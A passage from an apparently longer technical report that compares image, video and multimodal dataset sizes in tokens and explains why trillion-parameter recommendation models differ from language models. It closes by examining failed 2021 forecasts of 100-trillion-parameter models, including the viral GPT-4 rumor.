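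For some entries, probably including gpt-oss-120b, compute cannot be split into separate parameter and token factors because the token count was derived from the compute estimate. Such entries are hard to spot. For Grok-1, multiplying six by the 79 billion active parameters and the listed 6.2 trillion tokens gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the listed compute. The figures would match whether the staff calculated compute from a known token count or tokens from a compute estimate, but the entry adds evidence about how much text xAI used only in the first case.

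## Image, video and multimodal training datasets

Researchers measure text datasets in words or tokens, image datasets in images or image-caption pairs, and video datasets in clips or hours, so their sizes can't be compared directly. For example, Epoch AI lists 400 million data points for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and 350 million for RNNsearch, a 2014 translation system, but the first figure is a count of captioned images and the second is a count of words.

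### Converting images and video into tokens

One way to compare datasets of different media is to count the tokens a Transformer would process. Images are split into small square patches, and each patch or small group of patches becomes a token. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a family of models for text, images, video and sound, an image token covers 32 × 32 pixels. A video token covers the same area across four frames, and each second of sound takes 25 tokens.

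For an image of 1,280 × 704 pixels (roughly 720p) and a minute of video at that size, the sums are:

1. The image is 1,280/32 = 40 tokens wide and 704/32 = 22 tokens high, which makes 880 tokens.
2. A minute of video at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. At four frames per token, that is 360 steps in time.
3. The pictures therefore take 360 × 880 = 316,800 tokens.
4. The sound adds 60 × 25 = 1,500 tokens, for a total of 318,300.

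A minute of speech at 150 words per minute is about 200 tokens of text, so the video takes about 1,600 times as many tokens as its transcript. The number of video tokens also depends on resolution, and at 832 × 480 pixels the pictures in the same minute take only 140,400 tokens. Most of these tokens add little information because neighboring frames are nearly identical.

Meta's DINOv3 learns from images without captions or labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes taking two crops of 256 × 256 pixels and eight of 112 × 112 from each image, with one token for every 16 × 16 pixels. A large crop has 256 tokens and a small one 49, so an image takes 2 × 256 + 8 × 49 = 904 tokens. A batch of 4,096 images comes to 3.7 million tokens, which matches the figure in the paper. Over a million batches, the model processed 3.7 trillion tokens, about 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla, from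 about 4.1 billion viewings of images.

### Image datasets since ImageNet

| Dataset | Developer | Year | Images (million) | What comes with each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (competition set) | University researchers | 2012 | 1.2 | Label checked by people |
| JFT-300M | Google | 2017 | 300 | Noisy labels |
| Instagram images | Facebook | 2018 | 3,500 | Hashtags |
| CLIP's dataset | OpenAI | 2021 | 400 | Web text |
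| ALIGN's dataset | Google | 2021 | 1,800 | Web text |
| JFT-3B | Google | 2021 | 3,000 | Noisy labels |
| LAION-5B | LAION | 2022 | 5,850 | Web text |
| WebLI | Google | 2022 | 10,000 | Web text |
| CommonPool | DataComp team | 2023 | 12,800 | Web text |
| WebLI-100B | Google DeepMind | 2025 | 100,000 | Web text |
| LVD-1689M (DINOv3) | Meta | 2025 | 1,689 | Nothing |
| Cosmos 3 pretraining images | NVIDIA | 2026 | 767 | Captions |

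Early datasets were small because people labeled them by hand. Datasets grew quickly once developers accepted whatever labels or text the web supplied, and from 2021 most of them used captions. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI built CLIP's dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. The average query contributed only about 800 pairs, for a total of about 400 million. OpenAI never released the dataset, and most outside groups have instead used the public collections from the research group LAION.

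Published sizes for the same dataset can differ. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives 1.8 billion image-text pairs for ALIGN, while Epoch AI lists 1.6 billion. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) lists LAION-5B at 2.3 billion because its table counts only English pairs.

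Many public datasets also shrink after release because they consist of web links, and the linked images disappear. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) uses copies of two Google datasets, CC3M and CC12M, saved in 2021. The CC3M copy has 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million image-caption pairs, and the CC12M copy has 10.9 million of the original 12.4 million.

### How fast image datasets have grown

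Epoch AI's 2022 study of dataset sizes covered 55 notable vision models. Their datasets grew by 0.09 orders of magnitude per year, or about 1.2-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.08 to 0.11. Language datasets grew by 0.22 orders of magnitude per year, or about 1.7-fold. Measured growth in vision was slow partly because a third of the models from 1998 to 2016 used a standard dataset, either ImageNet or MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The rate for ten image-generating models was 0.43, but with so few models the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.64.

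The record sizes in the table allow a rough newer estimate. Each row below measures growth up to WebLI-100B in February 2025.

| Starting point | Date | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as used for the AlexNet model | September 2012 | 83,000 times | 2.5 times |
| Facebook's Instagram images | May 2018 | 29 times | 1.6 times |
| ALIGN's dataset | February 2021 | 56 times | 2.7 times |
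| WebLI | September 2022 | 10 times | 2.6 times |

The growth rate in the Instagram row is low because Facebook's dataset was very large for its time. The other three rates are close to the growth of 2.4 to 2.9 times per year in the text datasets of large language models, but they depend heavily on WebLI-100B, which Google DeepMind built to study the effect of scale. The image datasets that Meta and NVIDIA have described since are much smaller, so a trend line through typical datasets would rise more slowly.

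### Scraped, filtered and recaptioned pairs

Web pages often attach a short description, called alt-text, to an image, but much of this text is useless for training. Jia and colleagues found descriptions such as "1920x1080" and "alt_img", and their published samples include "file london barge race 2 jpg". They did only light cleaning, such as dropping text that was shared by more than ten images, shorter than three words or longer than 20. They argued that a large enough dataset would make up for the noise. Their model, ALIGN, did slightly better than CLIP at finding the right caption for an image and clearly better at finding the right image for a caption.

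Other developers filter much harder. They often use an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image, and discard pairs below a threshold. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) tested whether such filtering is worthwhile. They tried to download about 40 billion images linked from Common Crawl, obtained 16.8 billion, and removed unsafe content and near-copies of test images. That left about 13.1 billion pairs, from which they drew CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 billion. They then trained the same CLIP-style model on different datasets, always showing it about 13 billion samples, so smaller datasets were repeated more times. The table gives the share of ImageNet test pictures that each model classified correctly without training on ImageNet's labels.

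| Dataset | Pairs (billion) | Approximate passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.4 | 32 | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | 6 | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's CLIP dataset | 0.4 | 32 | 75.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 | 9 | 79.2% |

A model trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered part of CommonPool, scored 6.1 points higher than one trained on LAION-2B, with 40 percent fewer pairs. Training on the best filtered subset also scored 6.9 points higher than training on the whole unfiltered pool. LAION-2B has almost six times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but training on it raised the score by only 0.3 points. At this compute budget, the choice of pairs mattered much more than their number.

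Siméoni and colleagues found a similar benefit for images without captions. They grouped about 17 billion public Instagram images by similarity and sampled evenly across the groups to get 1.689 billion images. They then mixed in images resembling those in standard test datasets, along with some public datasets. In a shortened training run, accuracy on iNaturalist, a test of recognizing plants and animals, was 87.0 percent with the mixture and 70.1 percent with the raw pool. At the usual batch size, that run covers about 820 million images, fewer than either dataset holds, so the gain came from better selection, not a difference in size.

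DataComp-1B, LVD-1689M and the Cosmos 3 image dataset each contain about a tenth of the pool they came from, so the size of a final dataset is a poor measure of how much data its developer collected.

Filtering has a drawback that standard tests hardly detect. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) found that quality filters disproportionately remove images from less represented cultures. It also compared training on 10 billion and 100 billion unfiltered image-text pairs at equal compute. The larger set made no significant difference on standard, mostly Western tests, but on a test of guessing where a household photograph was taken, one pass over 100 billion pairs gave 41.7 percent accuracy, compared with 35.9 percent for ten passes over 10 billion.

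Recaptioning replaces or supplements an image's original text with model-written captions, which usually fit the image better than the alt-text does. *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations* (2026) combines the original captions with machine-written ones and draws eight at random for each image. Recaptioning can multiply the amount of text in a dataset without adding images.

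### Video datasets and what developers disclose

Hochlehnert and colleagues list the sizes of the main public video datasets.

| Dataset | Year | Clips (million) | Hours | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | 2019 | 136 | 134,500 | Speech recognition |
| WebVid10M | 2021 | 10.7 | 52,000 | Alt-text |
| HD-VILA-100M | 2021 | 103 | 371,500 | Speech recognition |
| InternVid | 2023 | 234 | 760,300 | Machine-written |
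| Panda-70M | 2024 | 70.7 | 167,000 | Machine-written |
| LAION-BVD, captioned part | 2026 | 55 | 168,000 | Machine-written |
| LAION-BVD, all videos | 2026 | about 1,800 | 13,500,000 | None |

HowTo100M has almost twice as many clips as Panda-70M but a fifth fewer hours, so the ranking depends on the unit. The clips in Panda-70M and several other collections come from HD-VILA-100M, so adding up the datasets' hours would count some footage several times.

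The largest video dataset grew 100-fold in hours from HowTo100M to LAION-BVD, or about 1.9 times per year. Nearly all of that growth is footage without captions, which developers cannot use directly to train a text-to-video model. At Cosmos 3's token rate for 720p video, the full LAION-BVD's 13.5 million hours would come to about 258 trillion tokens, seven times Qwen3's text dataset. Transcripts of the videos would come to only about 160 billion tokens, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, even if someone spoke throughout every video.

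Image, video and multimodal datasets are less reliably available than text datasets. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to download 130 million videos and got about 80 million. According to *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), the links and captions for WebVid10M may have been unavailable since February 2024, after the stock-image company Shutterstock sent a cease-and-desist request.

Developers of video generators disclose much less than the makers of public datasets. *VidaForge* (2026) finds that technical reports on many leading models devote little or no space to data preparation. The available figures differ widely. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026), a survey, puts the video behind NVIDIA's first Cosmos models at more than 20 million hours. That is probably the raw footage, since *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes splitting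 videos into clips, filtering them, captioning them and removing duplicates. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA reports 347.7 million clips from 3 billion raw videos. *Recast the Past* (2026) describes a generator whose developers used 2 million videos totaling about 8,000 hours.

Strict filtering has not always improved video models. *VidaForge* compared training a generator for one pass over a mixed pool of about 580,000 processed clips with training it for two passes over the better half. The mixed pool scored higher on a standard test of video quality in all three runs, averaging 60.6 compared with 59.7. The better half beat a random half of the same size by 0.3 points. The models were still too early in training to generate coherent video reliably, so a full-length run might favor the cleaner clips.

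### How large vision models are

| Model | Developer | Year | Purpose | Parameters (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Meta | 2023 | Image understanding | 1.1 |
| ViT-22B | Google | 2023 | Image understanding | 22 |
| Wan 2.2 | Alibaba | 2025 | Video generation | 14 |
| DINOv3 | Meta | 2025 | Image understanding | 6.7 |
| Summer-22B | not given | 2026 | Video generation | 22 |
| Cosmos3-Super | NVIDIA | 2026 | Text, images, video and sound | 64 |

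Vision models are much smaller than language models. In 2023, PaLM had 25 times as many parameters as ViT-22B. This fits the finding of Villalobos and colleagues that the size gap above 20 billion parameters was mainly a feature of language models. DINOv3 has six times as many parameters as DINOv2 but less than a third as many as ViT-22B. Wan 2.2 scaled open video generators to 14 billion parameters, according to *Summer-22B* (2026).

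Cosmos3-Super is larger partly because it contains two 32-billion-parameter networks. One handles text and interprets images and video, and the other generates images, sound and movements. Each token passes through only one network, so it uses about 32 billion of the model's 64 billion parameters. Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many per token.

Part of the difference comes from training problems. Siméoni and colleagues write that many earlier attempts to enlarge models that learn from unlabeled images failed because training became unstable. Their own 7-billion-parameter model kept improving at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 updates it got worse at marking out which parts of an image belong to which object. They fixed this by keeping the relationships between image patches close to those in an earlier copy of the model. The model also takes significant resources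 to run, so Meta distilled it into smaller ones.

### How models trained on text and images report their data

Epoch AI's table mixes units for models that handle both images and text. The 1.6 billion data points listed for Google's PaLI are image–caption pairs, while the 30 trillion listed for Meta's Llama 4 models are words or tokens, so Llama 4's dataset looks almost 19,000 times larger. If each pair counted as 340 tokens, PaLI's dataset would have about 540 billion tokens, and Llama 4's would be about 55 times larger.

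The figure of 340 tokens per image–text pair comes from *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), one of the few papers that give the split between text and images in tokens. Its models, with up to about a billion parameters, were trained on batches that were half plain text and half image–text data. The average image took up 254 tokens and its accompanying text 86. Images therefore made up about 37 percent of all the tokens processed, and the models were trained to predict only the text. Image tokens add to training compute like any others, but a total that includes them overstates how much text a model was trained on.

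NVIDIA reports that it pretrained the part of Cosmos 3 that understands images and text on 22 million samples, of which 18.8 million were image–text, 1.0 million video–text and 2.2 million text only. A sample might be one picture with a short question or a long video with a detailed answer, so the count can't be converted into tokens. The count also leaves out most of the data behind the larger versions, because NVIDIA started them from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, which had already been trained on other data.

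## Recommendation models with very large embedding tables

Recommendation models predict whether a person will click on, watch or buy something, and internet companies use the predictions to rank posts, videos, products and ads. These models have the largest published parameter counts of any AI systems. In 2021 Facebook, now Meta, described one with 12 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as Kimi K3. Nearly all of its parameters are in embedding tables, and each prediction uses only a tiny fraction of them.

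### How large a table gets

Much of a recommendation model's input about a person is a set of IDs, such as those of the user, the videos they liked and the creators they follow. An embedding table converts each ID into a list of numbers that a neural network can use. The table has one row for each possible ID, and training adjusts the numbers in each row. GPT-3 has such a table for its 50,257 tokens, but a recommender may need billions of rows to cover its users and items.

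A table with one billion rows of 128 numbers has 128 billion parameters. *MTrainS* (2023) calculates the memory that a model's tables need by multiplying the number of tables, the average number of rows, the numbers per row and the bytes per number. At four bytes per number, this table takes 512 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of six H100 chips and part of a seventh. *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that the tables in Baidu's advertising systems take up 10 terabytes.

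Developers can also give each combination of features its own row. Separate tables for 10,000 cities and 1,000 topics would have 11,000 rows in total, while a single table of every city-topic pair would have 10 million.

### Following one prediction

Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, describe the design that Facebook used. Suppose a small model of this kind has one table for a billion users and another for a billion videos, with 128 numbers per row, or 256 billion parameters in all. To predict whether a user will watch a video, it goes through four steps:

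1. It looks up one row for the user, one for the video and 20 for videos the user liked recently. It adds the 20 rows together, which leaves three lists of 128 numbers.
2. A small network turns 13 ordinary numbers, such as the video's length and age, into a fourth list of 128.
3. The model multiplies each pair of lists together, number by number, and adds up the products. Four lists make six pairs, so this gives six results.
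4. A second network takes the six results and the fourth list and produces a probability.

The model has read 22 rows, or 2,816 of the 256 billion numbers in its tables. If the first network has layers with 256 and 128 outputs, and the second has layers with 512, 128 and 1, as in a Facebook model listed in *DeepRecSys* (2020), the two networks have about 170,000 weights and the whole prediction takes about 345,000 operations. A dense language model with 256 billion parameters would need 512 billion operations to process one token, about 1.5 million times as many.

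Adding another billion videos would add 128 billion parameters but no arithmetic, because the model would still read 22 rows.

### The records of 12 trillion and 100 trillion

Mudigere, Hao and colleagues tested a training system on three Facebook models with 332 billion, 793 billion and 12 trillion parameters (*Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models*, 2021). The largest model has a few tables with about 10 billion rows of 256 numbers each. Each of these tables has about 2.56 trillion parameters, so fewer than five of them account for the total.

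Storing each parameter in four bytes, with four more for the optimizer, would have taken 96 terabytes. Mudigere and colleagues cut this to about 24 terabytes by using two-byte parameters and keeping one optimizer value per row instead of one per parameter. The model then barely fit into 16 servers, with recently used rows in the GPUs' fast memory and the rest in ordinary memory.

*Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), by a team mainly from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, went much further. Two training examples rarely use the same row of an embedding table, so the computers in its training system update rows without waiting for one another. But every example uses the network's weights, so the computers synchronize their updates to those.

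Lian and colleagues tested Persia on a real Kuaishou video recommender with 2 trillion parameters in its embedding tables and 34 million in its neural network, trained on 3 billion records from seven days of use. It reached an AUC of 72.63 percent, the same as slower, fully synchronous training. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Updating both the tables and the network asynchronously lowered the AUC to 72.16 percent. Lian and colleagues consider even a drop of 0.1 percent unacceptable, because it might cost a million dollars in revenue.

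The 100-trillion-parameter model was only a capacity test. Lian and colleagues added random IDs to a public set of 44 million ad records until the embedding tables were large enough. At 128 parameters per row, the tables would have about 780 billion rows, so each record would have to use almost 18,000 different rows for one pass over the data to reach them all. The researchers measured how many examples the system processed per second but did not report accuracy, which would have meant little with random IDs.

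| Model | Parameters (trillion) | Evidence of quality | Speed reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, click prediction and similar tasks | 0.793 | Equal to or better than the previous training system | Yes |
| Facebook, largest model | 12 | None published | Yes |
| Kuaishou, video recommendation | 2 | AUC of 72.63 percent | Yes |
| Persia, random IDs | 100 | None | Yes |

The 12-trillion-parameter model is a less clear case than Persia's. Mudigere and colleagues say all three of their models were deployed in production, so the largest presumably made useful predictions. But they checked quality only for the 793-billion-parameter model and used the largest to test how much their hardware could hold.

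Lian and colleagues trace the growth of recommenders from a Google model with one billion parameters in 2016 to a Facebook model with 12 trillion, or about 6.5-fold growth per year. They write that every jump in size brought a significant gain in quality. Their experiments do not test this claim, because they compare ways of training a given model rather than tables of different sizes.

### What the parameters do

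The table below gives the number of operations per training example for each stored parameter. An example is one token for a language model and one prediction for a recommender.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Operations per example (million) | Operations per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 | 1,050,000 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (sparse) | 1,600 | 294,000 | 0.18 |
| Facebook, 793 billion | 793 | 638 | 0.0008 |
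| Facebook, 332 billion | 332 | 60 | 0.0002 |
| Facebook, 12 trillion | 12,000 | 5 | 0.0000004 |

Facebook's largest model uses the fewest operations of the three, less than a hundredth as many as the 793-billion-parameter model. Its system processed 1.7 million examples per second. A year at that speed would have used about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

Persia's capacity test showed the same thing by experiment. Persia's training speed stayed roughly constant as the tables grew 16-fold, from 6.25 trillion to 100 trillion parameters.

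Sparse language models also leave most of their parameters unused at any moment, but they use a much larger fraction than recommenders do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 3 percent of its parameters on each token. If Facebook's largest model has 20 tables and reads 20 rows from each, it uses about 100,000 table parameters per prediction, or one in every 117 million.

The second difference is what the chosen parameters do. An expert transforms its input, whereas an embedding row stores a description of one user or item, which the model looks up by ID alone. The row is also trained only on examples that contain its ID. If 50 people saw a video, its row is trained on about 50 showings and any later examples that list the video in a user's history, while an average expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is trained on about 520 billion tokens.

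A larger table therefore lets a recommender store information about more individual things, or more detail about each, but does not let it do longer or more complex calculations. The 100-trillion figure is thus not a precedent for forecasts of language models of that size.

### Recommenders and Word2Vec in size charts

Epoch AI's 2021 survey lists Facebook's 12-trillion-parameter model as the largest it found, but it included too few recommenders to show whether they had always been so large. On a chart of total parameters, this model sets a 2021 record that no language model in the earlier sections has reached. Villalobos and colleagues kept recommenders out of their language-model trend by placing them in the "other" category. Mudigere and colleagues avoided the problem by charting model size and training compute separately.

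Leaving embeddings out of the count barely changes GPT-3's size, but it would reduce Kuaishou's recommender from 2 trillion parameters to 34 million.

The same issue affects older language systems. Word2Vec, from 2013, has one row for each word in its vocabulary, so a single table with a million words and 300 numbers per word would have 300 million parameters, close to the 340 million of BERT-Large in 2018. But each Word2Vec training step uses only the rows for the few words involved, while BERT-Large uses nearly all its parameters on every passage. Epoch AI says that language systems were historically larger than those in other fields because their size depended on vocabulary, and cites the Hiero translation system of 2005 as another example.

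It may also explain why a gap in model sizes followed GPT-3 but not Word2Vec. A larger vocabulary makes a model bigger without making it much more expensive to train, so competitors could easily match Word2Vec's size.

### Recommenders that scale like language models

For years, making recommendation models larger brought limited gains. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that Meta's conventional models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. The team replaced these models with "generative recommenders", which have up to 1.5 trillion parameters and kept improving with more compute.

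A generative recommender treats a person's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. The sequence alternates between items and the person's actions on them, such as "video A, watched to the end, video B, skipped". The model learns to predict each action from everything before it. This removes the need for most of the thousands of features that engineers had designed by hand.

Training on whole sequences also saves compute. A conventional system makes a separate training example each time it shows an item, so an attention-based model trained this way would have to process a user's history again for each example. A generative recommender processes the history once and learns from all the actions in it.

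Serving has a similar problem, because a system may have to score tens of thousands of candidate items for one request. Zhai and colleagues process many candidates together with a single copy of the user's history. The computation in attention grows with the square of the sequence length. For a history of 2,048 entries and 64 candidates, scoring each candidate separately would take about 64 × 2,048² steps, while scoring them together would take about 2,112², or 60 times fewer. Their ranking model does 285 times as much computation as the one it replaced, yet it scored candidates 1.5 to 3 times as fast on the same hardware budget.

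In online tests against Meta's existing ranking system, the new model raised the main engagement metric by 12.4 percent and the main consumption metric by 4.4 percent. The existing system was a strong baseline because hundreds of people had worked on it over several years. At small compute budgets, conventional models could still do better because of their hand-designed features.

Zhai and colleagues measured prediction error by normalized entropy, which is 1 for a model that always predicts the average rate and lower for better models. Their fitted line for ranking is:

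normalized entropy = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln C

C is the training compute per day, in units of 10¹⁵ operations. Each doubling of compute lowers the error by 0.0037. The researchers regard a reduction of 0.001 as significant because it generally improves Meta's main business measures by about 0.5 percent. The relationship held over a thousandfold range of compute. They call it a power law, but the formula is logarithmic.

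At the top of that range, a year of training uses nearly as much compute as training GPT-3 or Llama 2 did. The comparison is per year because recommenders train continuously on new data rather than in one final run. Their largest configuration has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, which gives a Transformer about 300 million parameters outside its embeddings by the rule of 12 × L × d². If the 1.5-trillion-parameter model has a similar shape, its embedding tables still hold more than 99.9 percent of its parameters, but the other parameters now account for nearly as much compute in a year as training GPT-3 took.

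Other teams have continued in this direction. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) cites two 2025 reports on Kuaishou's OneRec, and *Discrimination Is Generation* (2026) cites OneMall, Kuaishou's 2026 family of generative recommenders for online shopping.

*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a way to add layers to Meta's design with less computation. Adding layers had improved predictions but came to require too much computation, so the new version runs only some of its layers on a long history (3,072 entries in one experiment) and the rest on 512 entries. Attention over the shorter history takes about a thirty-sixth of the computation per layer. In 30-day tests on a video platform with billions of daily users, the new version raised consumption by 4.1 percent and several kinds of engagement by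 2 to 8 percent over the original design. The broadest measures, including visits and daily users, rose by only 0.04 to 0.2 percent.

Gains of that size can still justify a lot of compute. *LLaTTE* (2026), which fits scaling laws for ad recommendation, trained each of its models on 30 billion examples with 128 H100 chips. It treats a 0.02 percent reduction in normalized entropy as enough to increase revenue measurably, about a tenth of the threshold Zhai and colleagues used.

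## Forecasts of trillion- and hundred-trillion-parameter models

In 2021, executives at two chip companies predicted that language models would reach 100 trillion parameters within a few years. As of 2026, the largest model whose parameter count outsiders can check is Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the most specific forecast in an April 2021 keynote (Nvidia, 2021). He said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and he expected "multi-trillion-parameter models by next year" and models with over 100 trillion parameters by 2023.

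Nvidia's slide for this forecast plots seven models, from ELMo (94 million parameters, 2018) to GPT-3. GPT-3 is about 1,860 times as large as ELMo, or 10.9 doublings, and appeared 27 months later, which gives a doubling time of 2.5 months. Huang's rate therefore matches a line through the first and last points. If the series had ended one model earlier, with Turing-NLG, the doubling time would have been 3.2 months, which means growth of 14 times per year instead of 28.

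The keynote also contained a reason to doubt the forecast. Huang said a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, then the fifth fastest in the world. A dense model 100 times as large, trained on the same amount of text, would have taken 25 to 33 years.

Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told VentureBeat in August 2021 that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years and needed over 1,000 times more compute. He was announcing a system that could support models of up to 120 trillion parameters. Cerebras sold hardware for training large models, so it had a commercial interest in the trend continuing.

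*Large Language Models*, a post published that October by the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, was more skeptical. It estimated that model size was growing tenfold each year and called this "another Moore's Law", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But it argued against chasing the trend. It estimated that repeating the Megatron-Turing NLG training run would cost close to $100 million in hardware, warned of diminishing returns and advised readers to use smaller models.

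The table compares these forecasts with the largest models of the time, excluding tests of hardware capacity. The last two rows assume tenfold yearly growth from Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters in October 2021.

| Forecast | Date | Forecast size (trillion) | Model for comparison (trillion) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2022 | several | 1.6 (Switch Transformer) | |
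| Nvidia | 2023 | over 100 | 1.8 (GPT-4, from leaks) | over 55 |
| Tenfold yearly growth | October 2023 | 53 | 1.8 (GPT-4, from leaks) | 29 |
| Tenfold yearly growth | July 2026 | about 30,000 | 2.8 (Kimi K3) | about 11,000 |

The forecasts were even less accurate for dense models, the only kind on Nvidia's slide. *Scaling AI Cost and Performance of AI at the Leading Edge*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG as the largest publicly known dense models. Both have a little over half a trillion parameters.

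### The claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters

In August 2021, Feldman told *Wired* that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. In *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, which is partly an apology, the blogger Alberto Romero later traced how the claim spread.

Romero's article of September 2021 was headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3". The article dropped Feldman's "about" and changed "several years" to "a few years". It got 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches. Soon afterwards, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure at an online meetup but asked the audience not to share what he said. Romero published a correction in April 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, charts showing GPT-3 as a dot beside a huge GPT-4 spread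 much further than before, and two of them got five million views on Twitter. Romero thinks people had a strong incentive to post about a popular subject and little reason to check the source.

The figure may also have stuck because it matched a familiar estimate of the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in the human brain. Hugging Face's post repeated the GPT-4 claim beside an estimate of 100 trillion synapses. Huang had put the number at 125 trillion and called it "a very loose comparison". Cerebras advertised its system as able to run "brain-scale" networks, and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* noted that the system's capacity exceeded the brain's synapse count.

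Matching the brain's synapse count is weak evidence of a network's ability. Hugging Face pointed out in its post that the brain does not devote all its synapses to language, and the Persia recommender reached 100 trillion parameters in 2021 by filling its tables with random IDs.

Altman denied the claim in a January 2023 interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC. According to Futurism, he called it "complete bullshit" and said he did not know where the rumors came from. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the chart. In its coverage of the denial, The Hindu mistakenly described the chart as comparing how much data the two models had trained on, when it compared their parameter counts.

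OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, Feldman's number was about 55 times too high. He may have misunderstood OpenAI, or heard about an ambition for a later model. Before the release, Romero considered the second possibility because GPT-4 was rumored for early or mid-2023, sooner than Feldman's "several years".

### Runs that tested capacity

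Two research teams ran language models with far more than two trillion parameters. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters that Alibaba trained in about ten days on 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs.

Memory was the main obstacle. At 16 bytes per parameter, training 10 trillion parameters takes 160 terabytes, and 512 GPUs with 32 gigabytes each hold only 16. The team got around this in two stages:

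1. In the first stage, all the layers share one set of weights. With L layers, the weights and the optimizer's numbers take up 1/L of the usual memory, so the model can train quickly on large batches.
2. The team then copies the shared weights into every layer. At that moment, the full-size model computes exactly what the small one did.
3. In the second stage, each layer's weights change separately. This is much slower, and the computers keep some of the weights in ordinary memory because the GPUs have no room for them.

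To choose when to switch, the team compared the two stages at regular intervals, training for a short time, such as 30 minutes, in the second stage and then for the same time with shared weights. They switched once the second stage lowered the loss faster. In a trial with 36 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, the version with shared weights stored about 90 million parameters and processed 248 text samples per second, compared with 48 for the full version.

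Lin and colleagues report that the 10-trillion-parameter model predicted text better than their earlier sparse model, M6-T. This is some evidence of quality, but the run was too small to show what a model of this size could do. Even at their peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second each, 512 GPUs would perform only 5.5 × 10²² FLOP in ten days, less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. The method also fills a large model with copies of a small one, so a high final parameter count does not mean the model has learned correspondingly more.

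BaGuaLu, a Chinese project presented in April 2022, scaled to models with up to 174 trillion parameters on a Sunway supercomputer. According to The Decoder, the researchers trained a sparse model with 1.93 trillion parameters and showed that their software could also handle models with 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion. The South China Morning Post reported instead that the team had trained a 174-trillion-parameter model, the first to rival the brain's number of synapses. Showing that a machine can hold a model and update its weights is an engineering achievement, but it does not establish that the model would perform well once fully trained, or that anyone could afford to finish the training.

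These runs fulfilled Nvidia's forecast only in the most literal sense. A multi-trillion-parameter model existed before 2022, and a model with over 100 trillion parameters had run on a computer before 2023. But Huang was introducing software for training Transformers that customers would use, and no product came close to either size in those years.

### Why the extrapolations failed

Seven record-holding models over 27 months are too few to establish a long-term trend. They also came from a period when language models were still catching up with the largest AI systems in other fields. After that, each tenfold increase in a dense model's size needed at least ten times as much compute.

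Forecasts based on recent data can mislead in the same way, because they depend on which model is used as the starting point. Sparse models would reach 100 trillion parameters in about 2030 if they continued the 2.5-fold yearly growth seen between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, but around 2060 if they grew at the 11 percent per year seen between Switch Transformer and Kimi K3.

The Chinchilla rule then changed how developers used their compute. Under Kaplan's law, which developers were following in 2021, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters is the best use of about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run. This extrapolates the law far beyond one trillion parameters, where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail, but it shows how a model of that size could have seemed feasible. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same model needs 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP,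 or 2,400 times Grok 4's compute.

A dense model of that size was out of reach in 2023 under either scaling law, because even the lower figure of 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

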